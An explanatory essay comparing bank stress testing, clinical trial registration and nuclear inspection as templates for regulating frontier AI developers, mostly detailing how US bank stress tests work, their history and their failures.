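# Stress testing and mandatory inspection as templates for regulating AI developers

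## Three regimes and the problem they were built to solve

Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators all make safety claims that outsiders cannot check for themselves, and each field has its own tool for checking them. Bank regulators run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare under a specified severe scenario. In medicine, laws and journals require registration, a public, dated record of a study's plan made before the study begins. Nuclear agencies send inspectors who have a right of entry. Researchers, officials and some AI companies now want to adapt these tools to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to hosting outside evaluators with access close to an employee's. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors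 sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

### The shared problem

A company in any of these fields knows more about its own risks than the public does. It gains from understating them, since bad news drives away customers and investors or loses it a licence. Much of the cost of a failure falls on taxpayers, patients or people who live near the plant. Economists call the gap in knowledge an information asymmetry, and a cost that falls on people outside the transaction an externality.

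George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars is the classic account of how hidden quality can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000, half are faulty and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the share of faulty cars on the market rises, buyers lower their offers, and eventually most of the cars sold are faulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI firms, which get too little reward for governing their systems well if they cannot show that they do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect the same decline among developers, because careless developers can make similar claims to careful ones while spending less on safety work.

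The gap in knowledge can also grow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws on the history of fossil fuels and climate research among other cases, warned that a significant asymmetry can develop when companies research the effects of their own technology. The companies that hold the data then also have the most to lose from it.

It is harder to say how much of the cost of an AI failure would fall on outsiders. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, argued that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but if such AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold them liable. Each developer therefore has reason to hurry and to spend too little on safety. This is one expert's argument, not a result of the study, and it is weaker for smaller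 disasters, where a court can make the company pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay damages. It also argues that, unless the law changes, developers would probably escape liability for harms that arise from many AI systems interacting, because causation would be hard to prove.

The market might correct some of this by itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company known for careful work attracts recruits and customers, and that rivals then copy its careful practices. The evidence is mostly Anthropic's own experience of hiring. But reputation can only reward practices that outsiders can see, so the problem with Akerlof's cars remains. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation.

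What a regulator should do depends on whether hidden information or the externality is the worse problem. If it is mainly hidden information, disclosure may be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* particularly values audits and certificates, which work as signals because they are costly to fake, but concludes that where the externality is large and the information asymmetry deep, disclosure will not restore the incentive and liability has to. Among the tools from older fields, a trial registry mostly reduces the gap in knowledge, while a bank stress test can also change incentives, because shareholders carry more of a bank's losses when it has to hold more equity.

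### The events behind the regimes

The bank stress test came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Investors knew that American banks would lose heavily, but not how much or which banks. The Federal Reserve (2010), the US central bank, described the uncertainty around loss rates as "exceptionally wide". An investor who cannot tell a sound bank from a failing one has reason to avoid both. In early 2009 supervisors tested 19 large firms and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Ben Bernanke (2013), in *Stress testing banks*, called the exercise a critical turning point because it gave investors credible information about losses. Bernanke was judging his own agency's work, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, but the legal scholar Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, also credits that first round with providing credible information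 and helping the financial sector function better.

Drug regulators had required tests for decades before hidden trial results became a scandal. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, a 1938 law first required a safety review of new drugs before sale, and Congress strengthened the testing rules in 1962 after a worldwide drug disaster. These laws gave the evidence to the regulator, but doctors read journals, and companies could choose which trials to submit to them. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents. The company denied wrongdoing and settled. Leading medical journals then announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law added a requirement to report results. With a registry, readers can see that a trial took place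 even if no paper ever appears. They can also see its primary outcome, the one result the researchers chose beforehand as their main test.

The nuclear regime began because the materials and know-how used to run a power station can also help to make a bomb, and from the 1950s the United States and other suppliers were exporting them. Governments wanted to know whether countries that had imported reactors for electricity were using them for that purpose, so they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are measures for checking whether declared material stays in peaceful use.

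Nuclear safety inspections, which people often confuse with safeguards, are meant to prevent accidents rather than bomb-making. National regulators inspect power plants to check that operators run them safely. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently assigns resident inspectors to individual plants, a practice it began in the late 1970s and expanded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. An IAEA inspector can account for every kilogram of uranium without learning whether the cooling pumps work. Safeguards also have to work against a government that may be lying, while safety inspectors mostly look for error, neglect and cut corners. Finding out whether an AI developer has secretly trained an undeclared model is the kind of problem safeguards address, while checking whether it follows its own safety procedures is closer to the resident inspector's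 job.

### Five parts of a regime

Five questions are enough to describe any of these regimes: whom it covers, what evidence it requires, who checks that evidence, what the public sees, and what the consequences of failure are. Nuclear inspection needs two columns in the table. The capital ratio in the bank column is a bank's loss-absorbing equity divided by its risk-weighted assets.

| | Bank stress test (US) | Clinical trial registration (US) | Nuclear safeguards (international) | Nuclear plant safety (US) |
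|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Large banks, 32 of them in 2026 | Sponsors of most drug and device trials after the earliest stage | Mainly states without nuclear weapons | Companies licensed to run a power reactor |
| **Evidence** | Data on the bank's finances and risks, which the regulator puts through its own scenario and models | The trial's plan, including its primary outcome, and later its results | A declaration of nuclear material, with the records behind it | The plant itself, its staff and its paperwork |
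| **Checker** | The Federal Reserve | Registry staff, for form; editors and outside researchers, for substance | IAEA inspectors | Resident and visiting government inspectors |
| **Publication** | Projected losses and capital ratios, bank by bank | The plan and a summary of results | Yearly conclusions; most detail stays confidential | Most inspection reports |
| **Consequence of failure** | More capital, usually through lower dividends and share buybacks | Possible fines; refusal by journals | A report to the IAEA's board, which can go to the UN Security Council | Closer inspection, fines or an order to shut down |

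The bank column looks the most complete, since one agency writes the scenario, runs the models and publishes a figure for each bank. Even so, coverage varies from year to year, and a test may have no effect on capital requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026, because one class of bank generally takes part only every other year. All 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements in the June 2026 test, but the Federal Reserve (2026) had announced beforehand that the results would not change how much capital any bank must hold. Existing requirements stay in force until 2027 while the agency revises its models in response to public comment.

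### What outsiders can learn about a frontier model

A frontier model is software that has learned from enormous quantities of text and other data and can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, because better ones have appeared.

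Developers learn about a model's risks mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might set the model to break into a simulated company network, or try to trick it into giving instructions for a weapon, which its safeguards (training and filters) are meant to prevent. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* acknowledges that there is no settled way to sort these tests. They are also fallible. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in use, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

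The public sees the results in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its evaluations and safeguards. Some developers also issue periodic risk reports, which assess the risks their models pose and give the evidence for that assessment. In both documents, the company reports on itself. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release work for a business that wants to release it, and may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early.

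An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government examples, and METR is a private one. Brundage and colleagues report that the two government bodies found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. But most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products. Evaluators with deeper access usually get it under a private contract, and the developer can have a large say over the timing, the scope and what is made public. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, that would have more work if auditing became normal. An embedded evaluator, the kind Amodei promised to host, works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has since begun working with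 some embedded evaluators.

All five parts exist for AI in some form, but developers supply many of them themselves, and only a few jurisdictions have started to put risk management duties into law.

### Microsoft's study of eight fields

The closest earlier comparison is Microsoft's white paper *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025). In December 2024, the company's Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts from civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Experts wrote a case study of each field, and Microsoft drew its own lessons from them in the white paper. This kind of study is good at explaining how a testing regime developed, but weaker on whether one regime prevents more harm than another.

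In all eight fields, testing rules trade some goals off against others, such as safety against efficiency and innovation. The experts also agreed that early design choices are hard to scale down or undo later. Microsoft sorts the fields into two groups. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals require strict tests before a product reaches the market, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more adaptive, and their tests may serve more to inform people about risk than to trigger enforcement.

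Emphasis on one stage of testing can weaken another. Amanda Craig Deckard, a senior policy director at Microsoft, says in a closing interview for the company's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that drug companies do not always carry out the tests that regulators require after a drug goes on sale. The experts blamed regulators' limited resources and incentives that centre on getting into the market. With less testing before release, the software industry developed customs for reporting flaws afterwards, and some companies pay the researchers who find them.

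Where banks belong in this sorting is open to question. Judge, who wrote the bank case study, says that a regulator usually requires a bank that does badly to build up capital by forgoing payouts to its shareholders. Most people would call that enforcement, even if the 2026 round came without it. The strict group also contains two different approaches to nuclear regulation, which Cantero and colleagues describe in their case study. Some regulators prescribe how an operator must do things, while others set a limit on risk and leave the method to the designer.

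Microsoft develops and sells AI systems, so it would be subject to any rules that resulted from this work, which it says has shaped its contributions to public policy discussions. Because of that interest, the lessons Microsoft drew from the case studies need closer scrutiny than the case studies themselves, which have outside authors. One lesson is that AI resembles genome editing and nanoscience, general-purpose technologies whose risks become clearer in a particular use, and that testing should therefore cover finished applications as well as models. This is reasonable, but it also shifts some of the burden from the firms that train models to the many that use them. Brundage and colleagues focus more on the firms that train models, arguing that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model.

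Microsoft says reliable testing requires rigour in defining what a test measures, standard methods for running it, and results that people can interpret. These requirements all concern the quality of the test, so a company could meet them and still keep a bad result to itself. Trial registries were set up to expose such concealment, but the pharmaceutical case study, by Benamouzig and Carpenter, centres on approval, in which the state can veto a drug after looking at experiments.

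## How a bank stress test works

A bank supervisor can't put a bank through a real recession to see whether it survives, so each year the Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical one and calculates the damage it would do. The threshold for inclusion is $100 billion in assets, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The Federal Reserve normally publishes the scenario in February, and a bank's new capital requirement takes effect about eight months later, in October.

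### From scenario to capital ratio

The scenario is a set of paths for economic variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. In the 2026 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, the economy shrinks by 4.6%, and prices fall by 30% for houses, 39% for commercial property and 58% for shares. The recession only has to be bad enough that a bank with the capital to get through it could probably get through most others, so the scenario is not a forecast.

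The severity of the scenario depends partly on how well the economy is doing. The Federal Reserve bases the rise in unemployment on the current rate, and unemployment in the scenario generally has to reach at least 10%. The 2025 scenario started from lower unemployment, so the increase was larger, at 5.9 percentage points. Economists call this design countercyclical because the test gets harder in good times, when banks tend to take on risk and can most easily raise capital. Feldberg (2024), in *Stress Testing*, gave a congressional subcommittee another reason for the design: after a long calm, many bankers and regulators have never worked through a crisis, and a severe scenario can seem fanciful to them.

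Banks with large trading operations face two further blows, a sudden shock to market prices and the default of a major trading partner.

The banks then report their finances and risks on standard forms, and the Federal Reserve feeds these figures and the scenario into models built by its own staff. Roughly, a loan model uses unemployment and property prices to estimate the share of borrowers who would stop paying, and then the loss in dollars. Other models project what the bank would earn and spend over the same period. For each quarter, the Federal Reserve adds the earnings to the bank's equity, subtracts the losses, and divides the result by the bank's risk-weighted assets. Because the Federal Reserve uses the same models for every bank, a bank cannot improve its result by making optimistic assumptions about its own customers.

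The risk weights are cruder than the models. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the usual ones as 0% for US government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most corporate loans. A bank with $100 billion of mortgages therefore counts them as $50 billion of risk-weighted assets. Regulators derive these weights from past losses, and the stress test can correct for that. Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of bank supervision from 2009 to 2017, gives an example in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024). A scenario with a nationwide fall in house prices can show a much larger loss on mortgages than the historical losses reflected in their fixed weight.

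In 2026 the models projected nearly $708 billion of losses across 32 banks. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% in the fourth quarter of the hypothetical recession, then recovered to 12.7% by the final quarter, nine quarters after the start. The Federal Reserve bases the capital requirement on the lowest point. Using the final quarter would show a drop of only 0.1 percentage points, even though a bank could run out of capital before the recovery.

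A bank's earnings affect its result as much as its losses do. The drop of 1.6 points was the smallest since 2020, and the Levy Economics Institute puts the 2024 drop at 2.8 points. Banks had not become safer lenders, and projected loan losses rose in 2026, partly because loan balances had grown by around 10% the year before. But banks had also been earning more interest, and in the models, a bank with strong recent interest income keeps earning more of it in a recession. A smaller drop can therefore mean that a bank is more profitable even though its loans are no less risky.

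### The stress capital buffer

The Federal Reserve turns the drop into a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

**Buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets), with a floor of 2.5%**

During the financial crisis, some banks kept paying dividends and discretionary bonuses while their finances deteriorated, according to the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*. The formula therefore includes dividends, so a bank that wants to keep paying them through a recession has to hold the money in advance.

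Take a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that this total doesn't change during the recession and that the bank pays no tax.

| | $ billion | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Equity at the start | 120 | 12.0% |
| Losses up to the lowest point | −60 | −6.0% |
| Earnings up to the lowest point | +25 | +2.5% |
| **Equity at the lowest point** | **85** | **8.5%** |
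| Drop in equity | 35 | 3.5% |
| Four quarters of planned dividends | 5 | 0.5% |
| **Stress capital buffer** | **40** | **4.0%** |

The buffer sits on top of a minimum of 4.5%, which is the same for every bank, so this bank must hold 8.5%, or $85 billion. (Its lowest projected ratio is also 8.5%, but only by coincidence.) If the bank had only this 8.5% when the recession began, it would lose 3.5 points to the recession and pay out half a point in dividends, leaving it at exactly 4.5%. The requirement is the least a bank can start with and still meet the minimum at the worst point of the recession, provided the scenario and the models are right.

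An error in the models directly changes the capital requirement, except when the 2.5% floor applies. If the models underestimate this bank's losses by $10 billion, its buffer is one percentage point too low and it can operate with $10 billion less equity than it needs. If the bank lost only $30 billion, the formula would give 1%, but the bank would still have to hold 2.5%.

Of the 33 banks listed in the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), 14 have a buffer at the floor of 2.5%. Two of them are there only because they have yet to receive a buffer based on a test. For the other 12, a slightly worse result might have made no difference to how much capital they must hold. DB USA, the American arm of Deutsche Bank, has the highest buffer, at 11.5%, and a total requirement of 16%. JPMorgan Chase's buffer is at the floor, but a separate surcharge of 4.5%, which applies because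 its failure could endanger the world's financial system, brings its total requirement to 11.5%.

The Federal Reserve publishes the results in June and gives each bank a preliminary buffer. Before the buffer becomes final, the bank may cut its planned dividends, which lowers the buffer directly, or ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider the calculation. Once the requirement is in force, a bank that falls below it faces automatic limits on payouts and discretionary bonuses (Federal Reserve, 2025), but it can continue lending. The bank in the example has $35 billion more than it needs and could pay much of the surplus to its shareholders.

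### What the new rules changed

The Federal Reserve has kept the formula, but starting with the 2028 tests it will use the average drop from a bank's last two tests instead of the drop from the latest one. It proposed this change in April 2025, and the board adopted it by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Levy Economics Institute's October 2026 description of the rules still includes the four quarters of dividends and the 2.5% floor.

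The Federal Reserve's stress test reform is meant to make banks' capital requirements steadier. A bank's result can change because its loans have become riskier. It can also change because the economy has shifted or the Federal Reserve has rewritten the scenario or improved a model, all outside the bank's control. 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language report on the vote, says the Federal Reserve expects year-to-year swings in requirements to shrink by about half. The report also says that banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count.

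Suppose the bank in the example does worse in the following year's test and its ratio drops by 5.5 points. On that test alone, its buffer would rise from 4% to 6%. With averaging it rises to 5%, since the average drop is 4.5 points and dividends add another half point. The bank therefore holds $10 billion less than it would without averaging, and it catches up a year later only if the next test is as bad. Results have improved recently, so for now averaging would make requirements slightly stricter. The Levy Economics Institute objects that the delay would slow the increase in capital just when a newly recognised risk was growing. That seems right as far as it goes, but a bank that can't predict its requirement has to keep spare capital against surprises in the test. How much the delay reduces safety depends on how fast bank risks change, which varies a great deal from year to year.

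Requirements are already out of date for a different reason. They are frozen until 2027, so eight banks still have buffers based on their 2024 results. Michael Barr, a member of the board, voted against the freeze in February 2026. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he said he would rather have used the 2026 test, which reflected the banks' most recent risks. The vote was part of a longer dispute over how much of the models banks should see.

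### The first test, in 2009

The original stress test had a narrower purpose. Barr, who was at the US Treasury when it was run, describes it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as an ad hoc measure to reverse a loss of confidence in the banks. Officials wanted to know how much capital the largest banks would need if a severe recession followed the turmoil of late 2008.

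The 2009 stress tests relied much more on the banks than the Federal Reserve's tests do now. According to Tarullo, each of the 19 firms ran the official scenario through its own models and submitted its estimates. Supervisors reviewed these, compared them with independent benchmarks and then set their own loss figures. Existing rules let banks meet a 4% capital minimum partly with preferred shares and similar instruments, but the supervisors applied a stricter measure and wanted 4% in common equity alone, which absorbs losses first.

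In the following months the banks raised more than the $75 billion that the Federal Reserve had demanded from ten of them. Any bank that couldn't find investors could take the money from the Treasury, on fairly unattractive terms. Only GMAC, a car lender that later became Ally Financial, needed government money, which it got from a separate programme for the car industry.

Supervisors normally keep their opinion of a bank's health private, since depositors and lenders may rush to withdraw their money if a regulator calls their bank weak. In 2009 they published each named bank's stress test results. They reasoned that investors already feared the worst about all of the banks. A total for the whole industry would have shown the size of the shortfall but not which banks had one.

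Feldberg and Tarullo, who were both involved in the stress test and so are not neutral, think it worked. Feldberg, then a Federal Reserve analyst who covered several of the tested banks, told Congress that publication calmed the markets' worst fears, and that this was perhaps more important than the capital the banks had to raise. Tarullo also believes the test helped restore confidence.

Event studies offer more independent evidence, although the best-known one also comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. An event study compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino applied the method in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014) to the tested firms with listed shares, which excluded GMAC. They found that investors had already largely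 worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. When the results appeared, shares did worse in banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors seemed to expect.

This is good evidence that the published figures gave investors new information and that investors believed it. If they had thought the test was a whitewash, the size of a bank's shortfall shouldn't have moved its share price. It is weaker evidence that the test ended the panic. Eighteen share prices over a few days can't separate the test's effect from that of the other rescue measures, and Tarullo himself says the results both coincided with and reinforced a better mood in the markets.

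Officials didn't expect to repeat the 2009 stress test, and the Federal Reserve called the capital it demanded that year a one-time buffer. But the test's apparent success helped persuade Congress to require annual tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Since 2009 the tested banks' capital ratios have more than doubled, and their common equity has grown by more than $1 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve. Other capital rules became stricter over the same years, so the tests don't account for all of the increase.

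### Public money behind the test

Kathryn Judge, the legal scholar who wrote the case study of banking for Microsoft, thinks the 2009 test was honest because the government had the money to deal with bad results. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise capital from investors. Without such a fund, Judge argues, bank regulators hesitate to run any public test that might expose a weakness, because they could start a panic they couldn't stop. They are then tempted to write a mild scenario. With the fund in place, they could base the scenario on the hardships the economy was already going through and publish the results.

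The argument explains why the fund mattered in 2009 even though no bank drew on it to fill its shortfall. An investor considering a weak bank knew that the bank would get its capital even if other investors stayed away, and so had less to fear from investing. But the argument rests on one case, and other explanations are possible. The economy was in such a bad state that a mild scenario would have convinced nobody, with or without the $700 billion.

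If Judge is right, though, the ordinary annual test is at a disadvantage, since there is usually no such fund available. Supervisors now test banks in calmer times, which helps because a weak bank can then sell shares or keep its profits for a few years. An agency that tested AI models would have a similar problem if it found a serious danger in a model that millions of people were already using. It would be more willing to look for such dangers, and to publish what it found, if it had a way to contain the consequences.

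### Reviewing how a bank manages risk

Between the 2009 test and the introduction of the buffer, a bank could fail the stress test outright. From 2012, about 20 banks had to send the Federal Reserve a yearly capital plan that included their intended dividends and share buybacks. The Federal Reserve ran its scenario assuming the bank would make all of these payouts. If any capital ratio fell below its minimum in any quarter, the Federal Reserve would normally object to the plan, and the bank had to cut the payouts and submit a new one. The present formula is more lenient about payouts because it counts a year of dividends and leaves out buybacks. The bank in the example could plan $10 billion of buybacks without increasing its buffer.

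Banks also faced a qualitative review of how they arrived at their plans. Examiners checked whether a bank had identified its main risks, whether its data and models were sound, and whether its directors had questioned the results. The Federal Reserve could object on these grounds even if the bank had enough capital, as it did with Citigroup in 2014. Citigroup's projected ratios stayed above the minimums, but the Federal Reserve doubted the bank's ability to project revenue and losses in important parts of its global business. Because of the objection, Citigroup could not make the higher payouts it had planned.

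The reason for the review was that a high capital ratio is only as reliable as the information used to calculate it. A bank that doesn't know what it owns may report the wrong figures to the regulator, and will probably react slowly when a real recession starts. The drawback is that "sound" is a matter of judgement. Banks complained that they couldn't tell in advance what standard they had to meet, and a public failure was embarrassing and expensive.

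In March 2019 the Federal Reserve announced that it would phase out the qualitative objection for most banks, saying that the large banks had become better at planning their capital. In 2020 it also stopped objecting on quantitative grounds, as Sullivan & Cromwell notes, and introduced the buffer instead. Examiners still assess how banks plan their capital, but as part of ordinary supervision, which is confidential. In 2014 investors could read that the Federal Reserve had found Citigroup's planning inadequate. Today a bank with the same weakness might get a private letter, and its published stress test result would look healthy.

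Banks also run their own stress tests, and supervisors can learn something about management from these that they can't learn from the official test. A bank knows its own business better than the Federal Reserve does, and it can write a scenario around its weak points. A credit card lender might worry most about unemployment, while a bank that holds securities for investment funds might worry about a cyberattack that stops it from processing trades. The official scenario has to serve for both. But supervisors can see every bank's data and notice when one expects far lower losses than its rivals on similar loans.

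Judge values the banks' own tests for what they show about the quality of risk management. If a bank's loss estimate is well below the official one, the Federal Reserve's model may have missed something about the bank's customers, or the bank may be too optimistic, which is more common. Examiners can ask how the bank reached its estimate. If it can't explain its figures, or needs weeks to collect them from its own departments, they learn something useful about its risk management. In 2009, supervisors started from the banks' estimates, but the Federal Reserve now calculates the buffer entirely from its own models.

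## What bank stress tests missed, and the dispute over publishing the test

The Federal Reserve switched from the banks' models to its own, which removed the risk that bankers' optimism would skew the results but made every bank's capital requirement depend on a single set of models. An earlier American stress test, which set capital requirements for the huge mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had the same weakness. Both companies were passing it when they collapsed in 2008.

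### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by mid-2008 their holdings and guarantees covered about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. A 1992 law created a small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to supervise them and required it to design a stress test. Under the test, each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad housing and interest rate conditions, plus 30% more for other risks.

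OFHEO took almost a decade to write the rule, which came into force in 2002. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters in which it applied. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually paid $187.5 billion to keep them going.

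Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated default rates from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. In the older data, a borrower with a down payment under 10% was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was 16. Even with the correct house prices and interest rates, the model predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% at the end of 2007, when the actual rate was about 2%.

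They then tried two better models. One used the same variables as OFHEO's but re-estimated their effects every quarter from recent loans. The other added credit scores, missing paperwork, local unemployment and county house prices. The table shows when each model, run on OFHEO's own scenario, would first have projected losses above 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital the law already required for guarantees.

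| Model | Losses first exceed 0.45% | Projected loss at the government takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

The last row benefits from hindsight, since economists writing in 2015 knew which variables to try. But OFHEO could have re-estimated its own model at the time, and that alone would have produced the warning three quarters earlier.

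The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, when prices fell 11% from peak to trough. The national fall after 2006 was 18%. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to predict an unprecedented crash, because a test strict enough to prevent either company from ever collapsing might cost more than it was worth, but they do criticise the scenario's timing. Its prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default. With the real price path and the best model, the test would have shown the shortfall in 2006.

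Even that version had a serious flaw, because it counted only loans the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. When run on the companies' 2005 loans, the improved test implied that they could have survived the same crash with no capital at all, which the economists find implausible. Congress's audit office had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving them out amounted to assuming that the companies would stop lending.

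### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010 European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland had to accept an €85 billion rescue package, largely because of its banks. The test's weak point was its loss estimates, which came from the banks and their national supervisors, who had good reason to avoid bad news. In March 2011 the Irish central bank repeated the exercise with outside consultants examining the loans, and found that four banks needed €24 billion.

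Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, failed for a different reason. It passed the European test of July 2011 with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% against a pass mark of 5%, but by October it needed a government rescue. Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing it. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital to absorb losses, so more accurate loan models would not have revealed that Dexia was running out of cash.

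### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank also ran out of cash, in March 2023, after losses on some of the safest assets a bank can own. It had invested deposits in long-term bonds when interest rates were close to zero. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that pays $1.50 a year in interest. If new bonds start paying 4%, the old one will sell for only about $80. A bank that intends to hold the bond until it matures can keep valuing it at $100 in its accounts, and as Tarullo points out, the Federal Reserve's stress test used that figure too. But depositors can withdraw their money at any time, and if the bank has to sell the bond to repay them, it gets only about $80.

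Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. A 2018 law raised the general threshold for the stricter rules on large banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion needed only "periodic" stress tests, which the Federal Reserve interpreted as every other year. Silicon Valley Bank had grown past $100 billion in 2021, and its first test would have come in 2024.

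Testing it earlier might not have helped, because the 2022 scenarios contained no sharp rise in interest rates, as Hrung and Rothenberg (2023) point out in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate by five percentage points between early 2022 and May 2023. It builds each scenario around a jump in unemployment, and interest rates usually fall when unemployment rises, so a steep rise in both looked implausible. Hrung and Rothenberg calculate a correlation of −0.10 between changes in unemployment and in short-term rates since 1948, or −0.20 without the years after 2008. Such weak correlations may explain the Federal Reserve's habit, but they hardly justify leaving the combination out. Hrung and Rothenberg propose starting some scenarios from inflation or bond yields instead.

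They work for the American Bankers Association, a lobby group with an interest in showing that the exemption did little harm. Still, their point about the scenario is sound, and the accounting strengthens it. Even a scenario with soaring interest rates would have missed much of the loss if the test still valued the bonds at $100. Supervisors would have had to close the exemption, change the scenario and mark down the bonds to see the danger. A capital test would still not have measured how quickly depositors could withdraw their money.

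The Federal Reserve added scenarios in 2023 and 2024 that explored other risks. It published only combined results for them, and they did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

### The scenario that was out of date in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic made the 2020 scenario obsolete within weeks of its publication. The Federal Reserve's rules allowed it to write a new scenario and restart the test. Instead, it kept the old scenario for the results due in June and added a less detailed check of how banks would cope with three versions of the pandemic recession. A full test with an updated scenario followed in December, but it did not determine capital requirements.

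Tarullo thinks a stress test is most useful at the start of a crisis, when supervisors can see what kind of shock they are dealing with, as they could in 2009. He blames the delay in running a new test mainly on institutional habit. Randal Quarles, the official in charge, had said there wasn't time to restart the test and still meet the June deadline. Tarullo also mentions a more cynical explanation, that a new test might have stopped banks from paying dividends. Huge government support prevented a long recession, so nobody found out how much harm the delay could have done.

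### Secret or public models

Until recently, the Federal Reserve published each bank's results but not the full models behind them. It worried that a bank with access to the models would look for assets whose risks the models underestimate. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a recession, but the model projects 8% for one and only 4% for the other. The bank from the example in the previous section could swap $100 billion of the first kind for the second, and its projected losses would fall by $4 billion. Its required buffer would drop by 0.4 percentage points, even though the bank would be no safer. If other banks made the same swap, they would all be exposed to the same mistake in the model.

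One argument for publishing the models is fairness. The test can stop a bank from paying out billions of dollars, and a bank can't properly challenge a calculation it can't see. American law also generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and respond to public comments, and banks argued that the models were effectively rules. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Publication could also make the test more accurate. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* suggests that academics and risk managers may spot dangers that supervisors have missed, though it also predicts that banks will argue about the parts of a scenario that hurt them most.

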